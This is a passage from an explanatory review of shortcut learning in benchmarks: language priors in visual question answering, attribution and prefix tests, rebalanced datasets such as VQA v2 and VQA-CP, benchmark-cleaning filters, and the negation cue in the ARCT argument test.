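The study's strongest evidence comes from adding words to questions. If general words determine the type of answer, then putting them in front of a question should make the network answer wrongly, even if they don't change the question's meaning. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three prefixes using words with high attributions and three control prefixes using words with low attributions.

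| Words placed before the question | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 0 |
| "answer this" | 55.7% | 5.4 |
| "tell me" | 51.3% | 9.8 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% | 11.3 |
| Worst of the three controls | 46.9% | 14.2 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% | 25.6 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% | 28.6 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% | 29.4 |
| Worst of the three attacks | 19% | 42.1 |

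In the rows marked "worst", a question counts as correct only if the network gets it right with all three prefixes. This measures accuracy against an opponent who can pick the most damaging prefix for each question, so the drop from 61.1% to 19% overstates the effect of any one phrase. Each attack prefix alone lowers accuracy by 26 to 29 points.

Part of that loss comes from the unfamiliar form of the question, since the controls alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The fairest comparison is between two four-word prefixes. Accuracy was 49.8% with "answer this for me" and 32.5% with "in not many words", so the choice of words made a difference of about 17 points.

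These results avoid the weakness of the one-word test. Always answering "yes" scores 27.38% with any prefix, so the 19% cannot come from the network defaulting to "yes". On many questions, the added words must have changed a right answer to a wrong one. "Many" would do this if it makes the network answer with a number. This explanation fits less well for "in not a lot of words", which contains none of the six top-ranked words but still lowered accuracy by almost 26 points.

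### A network that needs five words

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the same tests on Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. It turns a question into a short program that selects rows and columns, performs operations such as counting or taking a maximum, and prints the result. It got 33.5% of the validation questions right, and kept more than half of that accuracy with only five words left.

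Four of the five are ordinary words: "many", "number", "after" and "total". The fifth is a symbol that the system adds to a question when part of it matches the table. The network also kept a separate set of numbers that indicate which columns the question seems to mention. It therefore had more information than those five items, and some of it came from the words that the test had deleted.

A constant answer like "yes" would presumably get very few table questions right, so keeping half the original accuracy is more notable here than in VQA. But the table itself can suggest an answer. With an empty question, about 36.9% of the operations the network selected were the same as with the full question. For tables with column names such as "gold", "silver" and "rank", the network tended to skip the last row, probably because medal tables in the training data often end with a row of totals.

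This can go unnoticed when the network's answer is correct. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the network chose the operation that takes the first row, which gave the right answer because the table was sorted by gold medals. Changes to the tables, such as reordering the rows, reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 23%.

Meaningless phrases lowered accuracy even more here than in VQA. Four of them, placed before or after the question, reduced accuracy to 3.3% in the worst case, while control phrases left it at 27.1%. Two of the four phrases contained "not", which the attributions had linked to three operations, including taking the minimum. Removing common words such as "a", "at" and "the", which people may well leave out of search queries, reduced accuracy to 28.5%.

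### Other searches for the words that matter

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important word from a question to the VQA network, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this as long as the network's answer stayed the same. On average, 2.3 words of each question remained. Accuracy did not change, because every answer stayed the same.

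Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the same words for all questions, whereas this method finds the most useful remnant of each one. The results can be quite different. The method reduced "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", and the network still answered "yellow", with 82% confidence instead of 83%. So "color" can be enough to make the network name a colour, but it isn't always necessary. Here "flower" and the photograph were enough, perhaps because people often ask about the colour of flowers.

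The same study shows that rankings of words by importance can be unstable. In one question about a text passage, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one seemingly unimportant word was removed. A word's score depends on the other words present, which a single ranking for a whole dataset does not show.

Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2019), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, looked for rules that combine words with parts of the picture. They ran Kazemi and Elqursh's design on a later version of VQA and recorded the question words, the region of the photograph that received the most attention, and the answer. They sorted the regions into 1,250 visual types, such as "night sky" or "people eating". A standard algorithm then searched the records for combinations of words and regions that went with a particular answer in at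 least 20% of cases, unless they set another threshold.

For questions containing "what", "time" and "day", the network tended to answer "afternoon" if the region was a bright sky and "night" if it was a night sky. For "what", "time" and "year", it tended to answer "fall" if the region showed leafless trees. In these rules, the type of answer depends on a few words and the specific answer depends on the picture, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected. Other rules don't require counting, such as answering "four" for the burners on a stove or the legs of a giraffe.

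The method needs only the network's answers and its attention, and it finds patterns across thousands of questions that attributions for single questions would not show. However, its rules are correlations, and Manjunatha and colleagues did not change the sky in a photograph to see whether the answer changed.

They also trained a network without pictures, and it got about 43% of the questions right. They read its answers to 200 random questions and judged 88% of them plausible. Asked for a kind of bird, for instance, it said "owl" when the right answer was "sparrow". The words of a question seem to indicate the type of answer much better than the answer itself.

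Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, applied the prefix test to VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. He calculated attributions on a similar network trained on VQA and considered only words with little content, which excluded "color". The words with high attributions included "what", "many" and "how". In one example, adding a phrase with "many" changed the answer from "yellow" to "1".

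Halbe then tested two networks trained for VizWiz. One was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, and the other used the design by Kazemi and Elqursh. Pythia's score fell from 53% on the original questions to 42.29% with the prefix "in not many words". The other network's score fell from 48.8% to 44.5% with the same prefix. Both drops are much smaller than the 29-point drop on VQA.

With empty questions, Pythia's accuracy was 35.43% and the other network's was 38.35%. These are 67% and 79% of their original accuracy, far more than the 44.3% in the "color" study. But the correct answer to many VizWiz questions is "unanswerable", because the photograph is blurred or shows the wrong thing. Under Halbe's strongest attack, Pythia gave that answer to 97% of questions and still scored 38.16%. A program that always answered "unanswerable" would probably score about the same, so with empty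 questions the networks did hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

"Unanswerable" is also often the right response to a garbled question. When Halbe changed a question's meaning by replacing words, the networks mostly answered "unanswerable", which he counts in their favour. The network in the "color" study was trained on a dataset where nearly every question had an answer, so it had few examples from which to learn such a response.

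### How reliable the attributions are

Mudrakarta and colleagues checked integrated gradients by testing its predictions. Changing words with low attributions usually didn't change the network's answers, while adding words with high attributions often did. They found further support in a third network, which answers questions about a paragraph of text. Other researchers had added misleading sentences to such paragraphs. When the misleading sentence left out a noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question, it failed to fool the network 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the other misleading sentences.

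Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with a set of axioms, requirements that any fair division of credit should meet. For example, the shares must add up to the total change, and an input with no effect must get no credit. Many paths from the baseline to the input meet these requirements. The team chose the straight line because it gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles, and they argued that no other path always does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that the method is unique under four other sets of axioms.

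A unique method may still not measure what a researcher has in mind. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, since that input is smaller along the whole path from the baseline. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. In a question, "color" and "bus" may depend on each other in a similar way.

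Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that only a suitable baseline gives reliable attributions, and lists four options for text: zeros, filler, the symbol for a hidden word, and the average of all word representations. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to avoid the problem, including a method that averages over many baselines drawn from real data. In VQA, this method would compare a question with other questions instead of an empty one. Words that occur in many questions, like "what" and "is", might then get less credit, which could change the ranking used in the overstability test.

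The path raises a related difficulty, because the points between filler and a real word don't correspond to any text. One variant moves from each point to the nearest real word. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which applies attribution to genetic data, argues that a combination of valid values may still never occur, and proposes routing the path through real examples instead. The same objection would apply to a question made of real words in an impossible order.

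Checking an attribution method by deleting words again requires choosing a baseline, because something has to replace the deleted words. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that such tests rank attribution methods differently depending on the replacement. A good result in a deletion test is therefore weaker support for integrated gradients than it seems.

The result for "color" does not depend heavily on integrated gradients, which only selected the word to keep. The accuracy after deleting the other words was measured directly, and anyone could have found a word that preserves half of the original accuracy by trying words one by one. If the ranking were unreliable, some other short list of words would preserve more accuracy than the published one, so the curve for longer lists gives a minimum for how much accuracy a list of each length can preserve.

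## Tests rebuilt so that the usual answer fails

Some researchers kept the questions whole and changed the pictures or answers that go with them, so that a network loses points if it relies on the usual answer. Niven and Kao later repaired the argument test in a similar way.

### The same question with a different picture

Zhang and colleagues started with yes/no questions from a part of the VQA dataset that has clipart scenes instead of photographs. They asked online workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. A worker could change the answer to "Is a cloud covering the sun?" by dragging the sun into open sky. About 6% of the test scenes could not be changed to flip the answer. For example, the clipart library had no rain, so workers could not change the answer to "Is it raining?" from "no" to "yes".

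After training on the original scenes, a network that read only the questions scored 78.90% on the original test and 65.98% on the balanced one. Always answering "no" scored 63.85% on the balanced test, so the network had lost almost all of its advantage over always giving the same answer. A network that also used the scenes fell from 79.20% to 68.08%, but training it on balanced scenes raised its score on the balanced test to 74.65%.

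Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a network was right about both scenes in a pair. A question-only network always scores zero on this measure because it gives both scenes the same answer. The network that used the scenes scored 9.84% after training on the original scenes and 34.73% after training on balanced ones. Tossing a coin for each scene would score 25%. The network trained on the original scenes probably scored so far below that because it usually gave both scenes the same answer.

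Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. For each VQA question, a program found the 24 photographs most similar to the original by comparing the lists of numbers that an image network produced for them. A worker then chose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to include a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The new dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs, almost twice as many as the original.

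The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases a different answer was rare, as with "What color is the banana?", where workers had to find a banana that wasn't yellow. About 9% of the questions ended up with the same most common answer for both photographs. Some of the usual answers that survived are therefore sensible, while others only became less common. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, report that "2" was the answer to 27% of "how many" questions in the new training data, down from 31%.

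Goyal and colleagues tested existing networks on the new data, before and after retraining. These are the scores in percent:

| Network or program | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| 2015 design | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| With attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 54.57 |
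| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

Without retraining, all four networks lost between 6 and 7 points. The question-only network, which takes no images as input, lost as much as the others. For the networks that do use images, part of the loss could come from the new photographs being hard to tell apart from the old ones. MCB's accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, from 81.20% to 70.40%.

After retraining, the question-only network still scored 43% on the dataset designed to defeat it. When a question has two photographs with different answers, a program that ignores the photographs can still be right about one of them, so it could score about 50% even if every question had such a pair. The 2015 design, which used both question and photograph, scored higher than always answering "yes", and the question-only network achieved 69% of that gain, compared with 77% on the old data.

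Counting pairs shows the weakness more clearly. After training on the old data, the network with attention answered about half of the new test correctly, but it was right about both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs and gave both the same answer in 59.9%. Training on balanced data raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%.

### Different usual answers in training and test

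The usual answers that remained in VQA v2 were the same in training and test, so a network could still gain by learning them. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by sorting the existing questions into new training and test sets, called VQA-CP for "changing priors".

A program first groups all questions that have the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into another. The program then adds whole groups to the test set one at a time. After each addition, it finds the group that covers the most test words still missing from the training set and adds that group to the training set. It stops when the test set holds about a third of the data, and the remaining groups go into the training set.

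No combination of question opening and answer occurs in both the training and test sets, but nearly all words in the test questions also occur in training. In the version built from the original VQA, "white" and "red" are common answers to "What color" questions in training, while "black" is the most common in the test. In the version built from VQA v2, "white" and "black" are common in training, while "red" is the most common in the test. A network that has learned to answer "white" whenever a question begins with "What color" will fail on both tests.

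Agrawal and colleagues trained each network on the ordinary VQA v2 data and again on the re-sorted data:

| Network or program | All, VQA v2 | All, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| Question and image, LSTM | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
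| SAN, with attention | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

On yes/no questions, every network did worse than random guessing, so the networks must have kept favoring answers that were common in training. Adding the photograph to the LSTM's input raised its overall score by less than 4 points and did not improve its score on yes/no questions. MCB lost 37 points on yes/no questions but only 11 on questions whose answer was neither a number nor yes or no, where the photograph had always helped most.

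A low score on VQA-CP doesn't prove that a network ignores the picture. Any program that relies partly on expectations from its training data loses points when the test reverses them, even if they were useful in that data.

### A network that recognises first and answers second

Agrawal and colleagues also built a network, GVQA, in which one part chooses the type of answer and another recognises what the photograph shows.

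When GVQA is asked "What color is the dog?", the first part of the model removes the opening words, uses "dog" to find the right region of the photograph, and recognises concepts there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry", from a list of about 2,000. The second part receives the whole question without the photograph and chooses one of 50 groups of answers, here the colours. The final part combines the two results and outputs "black", the recognised concept that is a colour. Because the first part recognises concepts without using the words "What color", it cannot learn that "white" usually follows them.

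GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts "shorts" from the question and checks whether it has recognised shorts on the person.

On VQA-CP v2, GVQA scored 31.30%, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the network it was based on. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 57.99% against SAN's 38.35%. It was 2.5 points better on number questions and less than half a point better on the rest. On ordinary VQA v2, GVQA did worse than SAN, scoring 48.24% against 52.02%, as expected for a network that relies less on the usual answers.

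Agrawal and colleagues replaced parts of GVQA to see which ones mattered, using the version of VQA-CP built from the original dataset. When an ordinary LSTM extracted the concept to check, accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 64.72% to 35.96%. Giving the image part the question's opening words lowered the overall score from 39.23% to 33.55%. Replacing the part that chooses the type of answer made almost no difference (39.40%), but that part makes the network easier to inspect, since a person can see whether the network chose the wrong type of answer or misidentified what was in the photograph.

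### High scores from reversed habits

A program that doesn't use the image can beat GVQA on VQA-CP v2. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, wrote one that counts the training answers for each question opening, then draws answers at random with the odds reversed. If "yes" was right 90 times in training and "no" 10 times, it answers "no" nine times out of ten. It scored 31.81% overall. Its scores of 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions were higher than those of any published method in their comparison. It scored almost zero on all other questions because they had too many possible answers.

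Re-sorting whole groups of questions makes the common training answers rare in the test and the rare ones common. Teney and colleagues found that most methods designed for VQA-CP exploited this reversal in some way, often without their designers intending it. VQA-CP had no validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They would then naturally keep the settings that most strongly reversed the training habits.

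In another demonstration, Teney and colleagues made a trained network give its second choice every time. This raised its score on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP from 42.98% to 82.44%, though the network had not become any better at using photographs. On 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers were still right, its yes/no score fell from 79.45% to 44.12%.

Researchers usually missed such losses because they checked ordinary performance only after retraining on VQA v2, whose answers are more evenly spread. Teney and colleagues show this with a method that pairs training questions with random photographs and teaches the network to give the correct answer a low probability for those pairs. At its strongest setting, the method scored 55.37% on VQA-CP, against 52.01% for the best published method in the comparison. Accuracy on the held-out questions fell more than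 10 points, from 64.73% to 54.24%. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be less than 3 points.

They recommend testing the same trained network on both VQA-CP and questions held out from the training set, and leaving out yes/no and number questions, which are easier to game. By that standard, a milder setting of their method probably brought a small improvement. It gained 2 points on the remaining VQA-CP questions and lost about 2 on the held-out ones.

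### Shortcuts that use the picture

VQA-CP changes only the link between the opening of a question and its answer. A network can also take shortcuts that use the photograph. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training data for such shortcuts. They listed the words in each question and the objects that an image detector found in the photograph, then looked for combinations that often appeared with the same answer. They kept those that predicted the answer correctly at least 30% of the time.

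The search produced about 1.12 million rules, many of them overlapping, and about 90% combined words with objects. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, the answer "tennis" is right in 98% of 667 training examples. The rule fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when there is a racket in front of a soccer field. Another rule, which uses only words, gives the answer "white" when a question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow", which is wrong for a question about a pink snow suit.

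Dancette and colleagues then collected 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown, a widely used network that represents a photograph as a set of detected objects, scored 63.52% on the whole validation set but 33.91% on these counterexamples. ViLBERT, which was also trained on captioned images, fell from 67.77% to 39.24%.

Shortcuts probably explain only part of these drops, since questions on which every rule fails are likely to be unusual and difficult in other ways. More direct evidence comes from rules whose answers a network gave even when they were wrong. One rule answers "skateboarding" if the photograph contains a skateboard and the question contains "sport", "this" and "what". It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong for four, and both UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time. But Dancette and colleagues chose the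 rules that best matched the networks' answers from a very large number, so such examples don't show how common this behavior is.

They also tried seven methods for reducing bias, most of which raise UpDown's score on VQA-CP by about 5 to 20 points. None raised its score on the counterexamples by more than half a point. The method with the highest VQA-CP score added 0.45 points on the counterexamples and lost 14.6 on questions that at least one rule could answer. This supports the objection that the methods were tuned to one particular reversal.

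### Training on the test to find its weaknesses

Many recent benchmarks consist only of a test set, so their designers cannot re-sort questions between training and test sets. Testing a model without images shows what it can already guess, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for such patterns before release.

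The test-set stress test divides a benchmark into five parts. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four parts, then answers the questions in the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different part held out, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. Comparing these scores with the model's scores before training separates the accuracy it already had from what it gained by training on the benchmark.

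| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The scores are based on the probability of the correct option or, for numbers, on how close the answer is. The gains come from unrounded scores.)

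The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates, and some of their patterns resemble ones already known in 2015. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. By contrast, Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on MMMU's multiple-choice questions, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models guess MMMU answers mostly from general knowledge.

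They also used the patterns to shorten VSI-Bench. Hand-written filters removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, such as those about objects of nearly standard size. They tested the shortened benchmark on LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average. For the model without the extra training, filtering hardly changed the gap.

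Automatic filtering widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of one type of direction question but only 2% of an easier type. Brown and colleagues point out that a text-only test cannot detect patterns that involve the images, so it would miss a rule like the one about rackets and tennis.

### Removing every question that a model guesses

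Asadi and colleagues, who had found that leading models keep much of their accuracy without images, propose a simpler filter called B-Clean. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images, and researchers remove every question that at least one model gets right. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, then discard any other questions it answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images.

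Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy before and after cleaning:

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
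| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, but luck accounts for many of these removals. If three models guessed independently at random among the four options of each MMMU-Pro question, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%, of the questions. B-Clean would remove all of these even if none contained a hint.

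The filter also keeps exactly the questions that the models got wrong when guessing from the text. If a model cannot make out an image and falls back on the same guess, it will be wrong again. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. As with VQA-CP, a score below chance suggests that the model relies on a habit that the test penalizes, and the score understates the model's visual ability.

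Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of the benchmarks, but their cleaned scores differ by only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to establish a new ranking.

Other benchmark builders use similar filters. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images to find questions to remove, and reports that over 70% of the examples in its "General" category could be answered without the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) identifies a question about the colour of a sidewalk as answerable from the text, because sidewalks are usually grey. Removing such questions makes a benchmark a better test of vision, but removing all of them would leave mostly questions about objects with unexpected colours, which are a poor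 sample of what people ask about.

*ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions meant to require several images, rewrites some questions instead of removing them. It also checks whether one image is enough to answer a question. The answer to one discarded question was Singapore, and either an image of the Marina Bay Sands hotel or one of the Merlion statue was enough to identify it. The model Qwen3.5-9B failed this question without images, so a text-only filter would have kept it.

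## How "not" came to mark the right answer in an argument test

"Not" probably became a cue in ARCT because of the instructions for writing the warrants. Similarly, many of the usual answers in VQA arose because workers wrote their questions while looking at the picture.

### From reader comments to test items

Habernal and colleagues picked 188 *New York Times* debates whose titles were yes/no questions and wrote two opposing claims for each. They randomly sampled 5,000 of about 11,000 highly ranked comments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then turned the comments into test items in eight steps, for about $6,000 in all.

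| Step | What the workers did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decided which side each comment takes | 2,884 comments that take a side |
| 2 | Marked the reasons in them | 5,119 passages |
| 3 | Restated each reason briefly | 4,294 reasons |
| 4 | Decided which claim each reason supports | 1,955 that point to the commenter's own claim |
| 5 | Wrote a warrant that links the reason to the opposite claim | 5,342 wrong warrants |
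| 6 | Checked that it fits the reason, and rated its logic | 2,613 wrong warrants |
| 7 | Changed it as little as possible to support the original claim | 2,447 pairs of warrants |
| 8 | Checked that only one of the two fits | 1,970 items |

The workers therefore wrote the wrong warrant first. In the item about declawing cats, the wrong warrant was that most house cats don't face enemies, and a small change in step 7 produced the right one.

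This order avoided a problem from an earlier project by other researchers, in which people filled the gaps in arguments freely and wrote sentences that varied too much to be useful. Editing one warrant into the other keeps the two alike, so a network cannot choose between them by topic or length. But if they differ by only a word or two, those words must reverse the meaning, and in English the word is often "not".

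Habernal and colleagues divided the items by the year of the debate. The training set has 1,210 items from 2011 to 2015, the validation set 316 from 2016, and the test set 444 from 2017.

### Adding "not" and taking it away

In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The wrong warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google", and the right one is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google". Adding "not" was about the easiest way to turn the wrong warrant into the right one.

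If the wrong warrant already contains a negation, though, the easiest change is to remove it, as in the item about cats. The order of the steps makes "not" a sign of the right answer only if workers tended to start with an affirmative sentence. Some pairs don't involve negation at all. In a published item about the Miss America contest, scholarships either "would give women a chance to study" or "would take women from the home".

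Reading the five items that Habernal and colleagues discuss in their paper would not have revealed the cue. In three, only the wrong warrant has a negation, in one both warrants do, and in one neither does. If anything, a reader would have concluded that negation marks the wrong answer.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment to test whether the order of writing caused the cue. A researcher could ask half the workers to write the right warrant first and then edit it into the wrong one. If the order matters, "not" should appear more often in those workers' wrong warrants than in their right ones.

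The closest thing to a test is one of the simple programs that Habernal and colleagues tried on their own data. It used a language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is, and chose the less probable warrant. They reasoned that a sentence made by rewriting another might be less coherent. The program scored 61.7% on the validation set without reading the claim or the reason, so the editing probably left traces in the warrants, though not necessarily the word "not". On the test set it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

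Habernal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". They based this on an experiment in which they doubled the training data by adding a copy of each item with the opposite claim, for which the other warrant is correct. Their networks then did no better than guessing, whereas the best had scored 56.0% on the test set after ordinary training. They suspected that the opposing claims were too similar for the networks to tell apart.

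That may be so, but the doubling also made every warrant right once and wrong once, so no word in a warrant could predict the answer. A network that had been relying on such words would fail in this way. The experiment shows that these networks could not learn the task without word cues, but it does not show that the original items contain no such cues.

### What the shared task revealed

In 2018 Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, who made ARCT, ran a shared task (an open competition) on its data and reported the results in *SemEval-2018 Task 12*. Of the 21 systems, the winner, GIST, scored 71.2%. The next two scored 60.6% and 60.4%, and the rest scored below 60%. Only the top three did significantly better than a set of random guesses that happened to score 52.7%.

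Habernal and colleagues then looked at the 32 test items that all 21 systems had solved and the 13 that none had. If the systems had guessed independently, there would almost certainly be no items of either kind. In the 32 solved items, the right warrant contained a negation, such as "propaganda is not the grease of the democratic wheels". In the 13 unsolved items, the right warrant was affirmative and the wrong one was negated. One unsolved item contains the argument that Christians have created a harmful atmosphere for gay people, and its right warrant is that many Christians take the Bible literally.

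They traced the pattern to the way workers had turned one warrant into the other. They proposed doubling the test set by adding a version of each item with the opposite claim and the warrants switched, which would penalise systems that rely on the pattern. Niven and Kao did this a year later.

Niven and Kao had entered the competition themselves and came fourth with 59.0%. In *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), which describes their system, they report that about 70% of the training items contain a negation, perhaps because negation is a natural way to produce conflicting warrants. They add that the negated warrant is right half of the time, based on figures of 25% and 26% for the two positions a warrant can have. These figures appear to be shares of all training items, which would make the negated warrant right in about 73% of the items that contain a negation, compared with the 50%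 expected by chance.

They also removed the claim from every item. After further tuning, their system scored 64.4% on average with the claim and 60.6% without it, so it kept nearly three quarters of its margin over guessing. If both warrants fit the reason and only the claim decides between them, a system that can't see the claim should do no better than guessing. But step 4 kept only reasons that point to the commenter's own claim. In one item the reason is that comments "add a lot to the piece", and a system could pick the warrant that is also favourable to comment sections.

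### Applicability, productivity and coverage

A few striking items don't show how much a word is worth over a whole dataset. For that, Niven and Kao introduced three measures in their 2019 paper. For a cue word k in a dataset of n items, they are

applicability α_k = number of items in which k occurs in one warrant but not in the other

productivity π_k = (number of those items in which the warrant with k is right) / α_k

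coverage ξ_k = α_k / n

Productivity shows how reliable the cue is, and coverage how often it can be used. An item with the word in both warrants does not count, because the word then gives no reason to prefer either. Five invented pairs show how the measures work:

| Right warrant | Wrong warrant | Where "not" occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Tourists do not harm the reef | Tourists harm the reef | right warrant only |
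| Most pupils do not own a laptop | Most pupils own a laptop | right warrant only |
| The old bridge is not safe | The old bridge is safe | right warrant only |
| Dogs learn to wait | Dogs do not learn to wait | wrong warrant only |
| Cheap food is often healthy | Cheap food is seldom healthy | neither |

In four of the five pairs, "not" occurs in exactly one of the two warrants, so its applicability is 4 and its coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. It is in the right warrant in three of those four pairs, so its productivity is 3/4, or 0.75.

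The word "do" also looks like a cue, with an applicability of 3, a productivity of 2/3 and a coverage of 0.6, but only because English needs "do" to negate most verbs. "Is" has an applicability of zero because it always occurs in both warrants or in neither.

Niven and Kao found that "not" was the strongest single-word cue in ARCT. They also list "is", "do" and "are", which had lower productivity, and the combinations "will not" and "cannot". Some of these presumably just appear with "not", as "do" does in the example, so their effects cannot be added together.

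### How far the word alone gets

The simplest way to use the cue is to pick the warrant with "not" if only one has it, and otherwise to guess. The expected accuracy of this rule follows from two of the measures:

accuracy = ξ × π + (1 − ξ) × ½

For the five invented pairs, this gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The next table applies the formula to Niven and Kao's figures for "not". It also shows the share of items that have the word only in the right warrant (ξ × π) or only in the wrong one.

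| Items | Productivity | Coverage | Only in right warrant | Only in wrong warrant | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 43% | 23% | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 27% | 17% | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 40% | 37% | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 39% | 25% | 57.0% |

The workers always wrote the wrong warrant first, so these shares mean that their edits added "not" in about 39% of the items across the whole dataset and removed it in about 25%. This fits the idea that workers usually began with an affirmative sentence and then negated it. In the 2017 debates, however, additions and removals were almost equally common, and it is not clear why.

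In the training set, "not" pointed to the right warrant in about 520 of 800 cases, far more than chance would produce, so a network could learn to rely on it. In the test set it did so in about 178 of 342 cases, which is well within the usual variation around the 171 expected by chance.

BERT's best run scored 77% on this test set, about 120 more right answers than guessing would give. The rule about "not" gives seven more than guessing, so the word alone accounts for roughly 6% of BERT's margin.

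Retellings often give "not" a much larger role. Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2020), in *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning*, write that BERT fell to the level of guessing on a version of the data without the bias from "not". But the mirrored test set neutralises every word in the warrants, so the fall cannot be attributed to "not" alone. Niven and Kao themselves call "not" "just one among many such cues".

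The calculation does not rule out that "not" matters in combination with other words. A network could learn that "not" suggests a right answer next to some words and a wrong answer next to others, and use this to answer more questions correctly than the simple rule does.

The shared-task systems did not follow the simple rule closely either. If all 21 had, they would all have been right on about 178 test items and all wrong on about 164. In fact, they were all right on only 32 and all wrong on only 13. One team even gave part of its system special features for negation, and scored 55.6%.

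### "Nobody" and "no" in pairs of sentences

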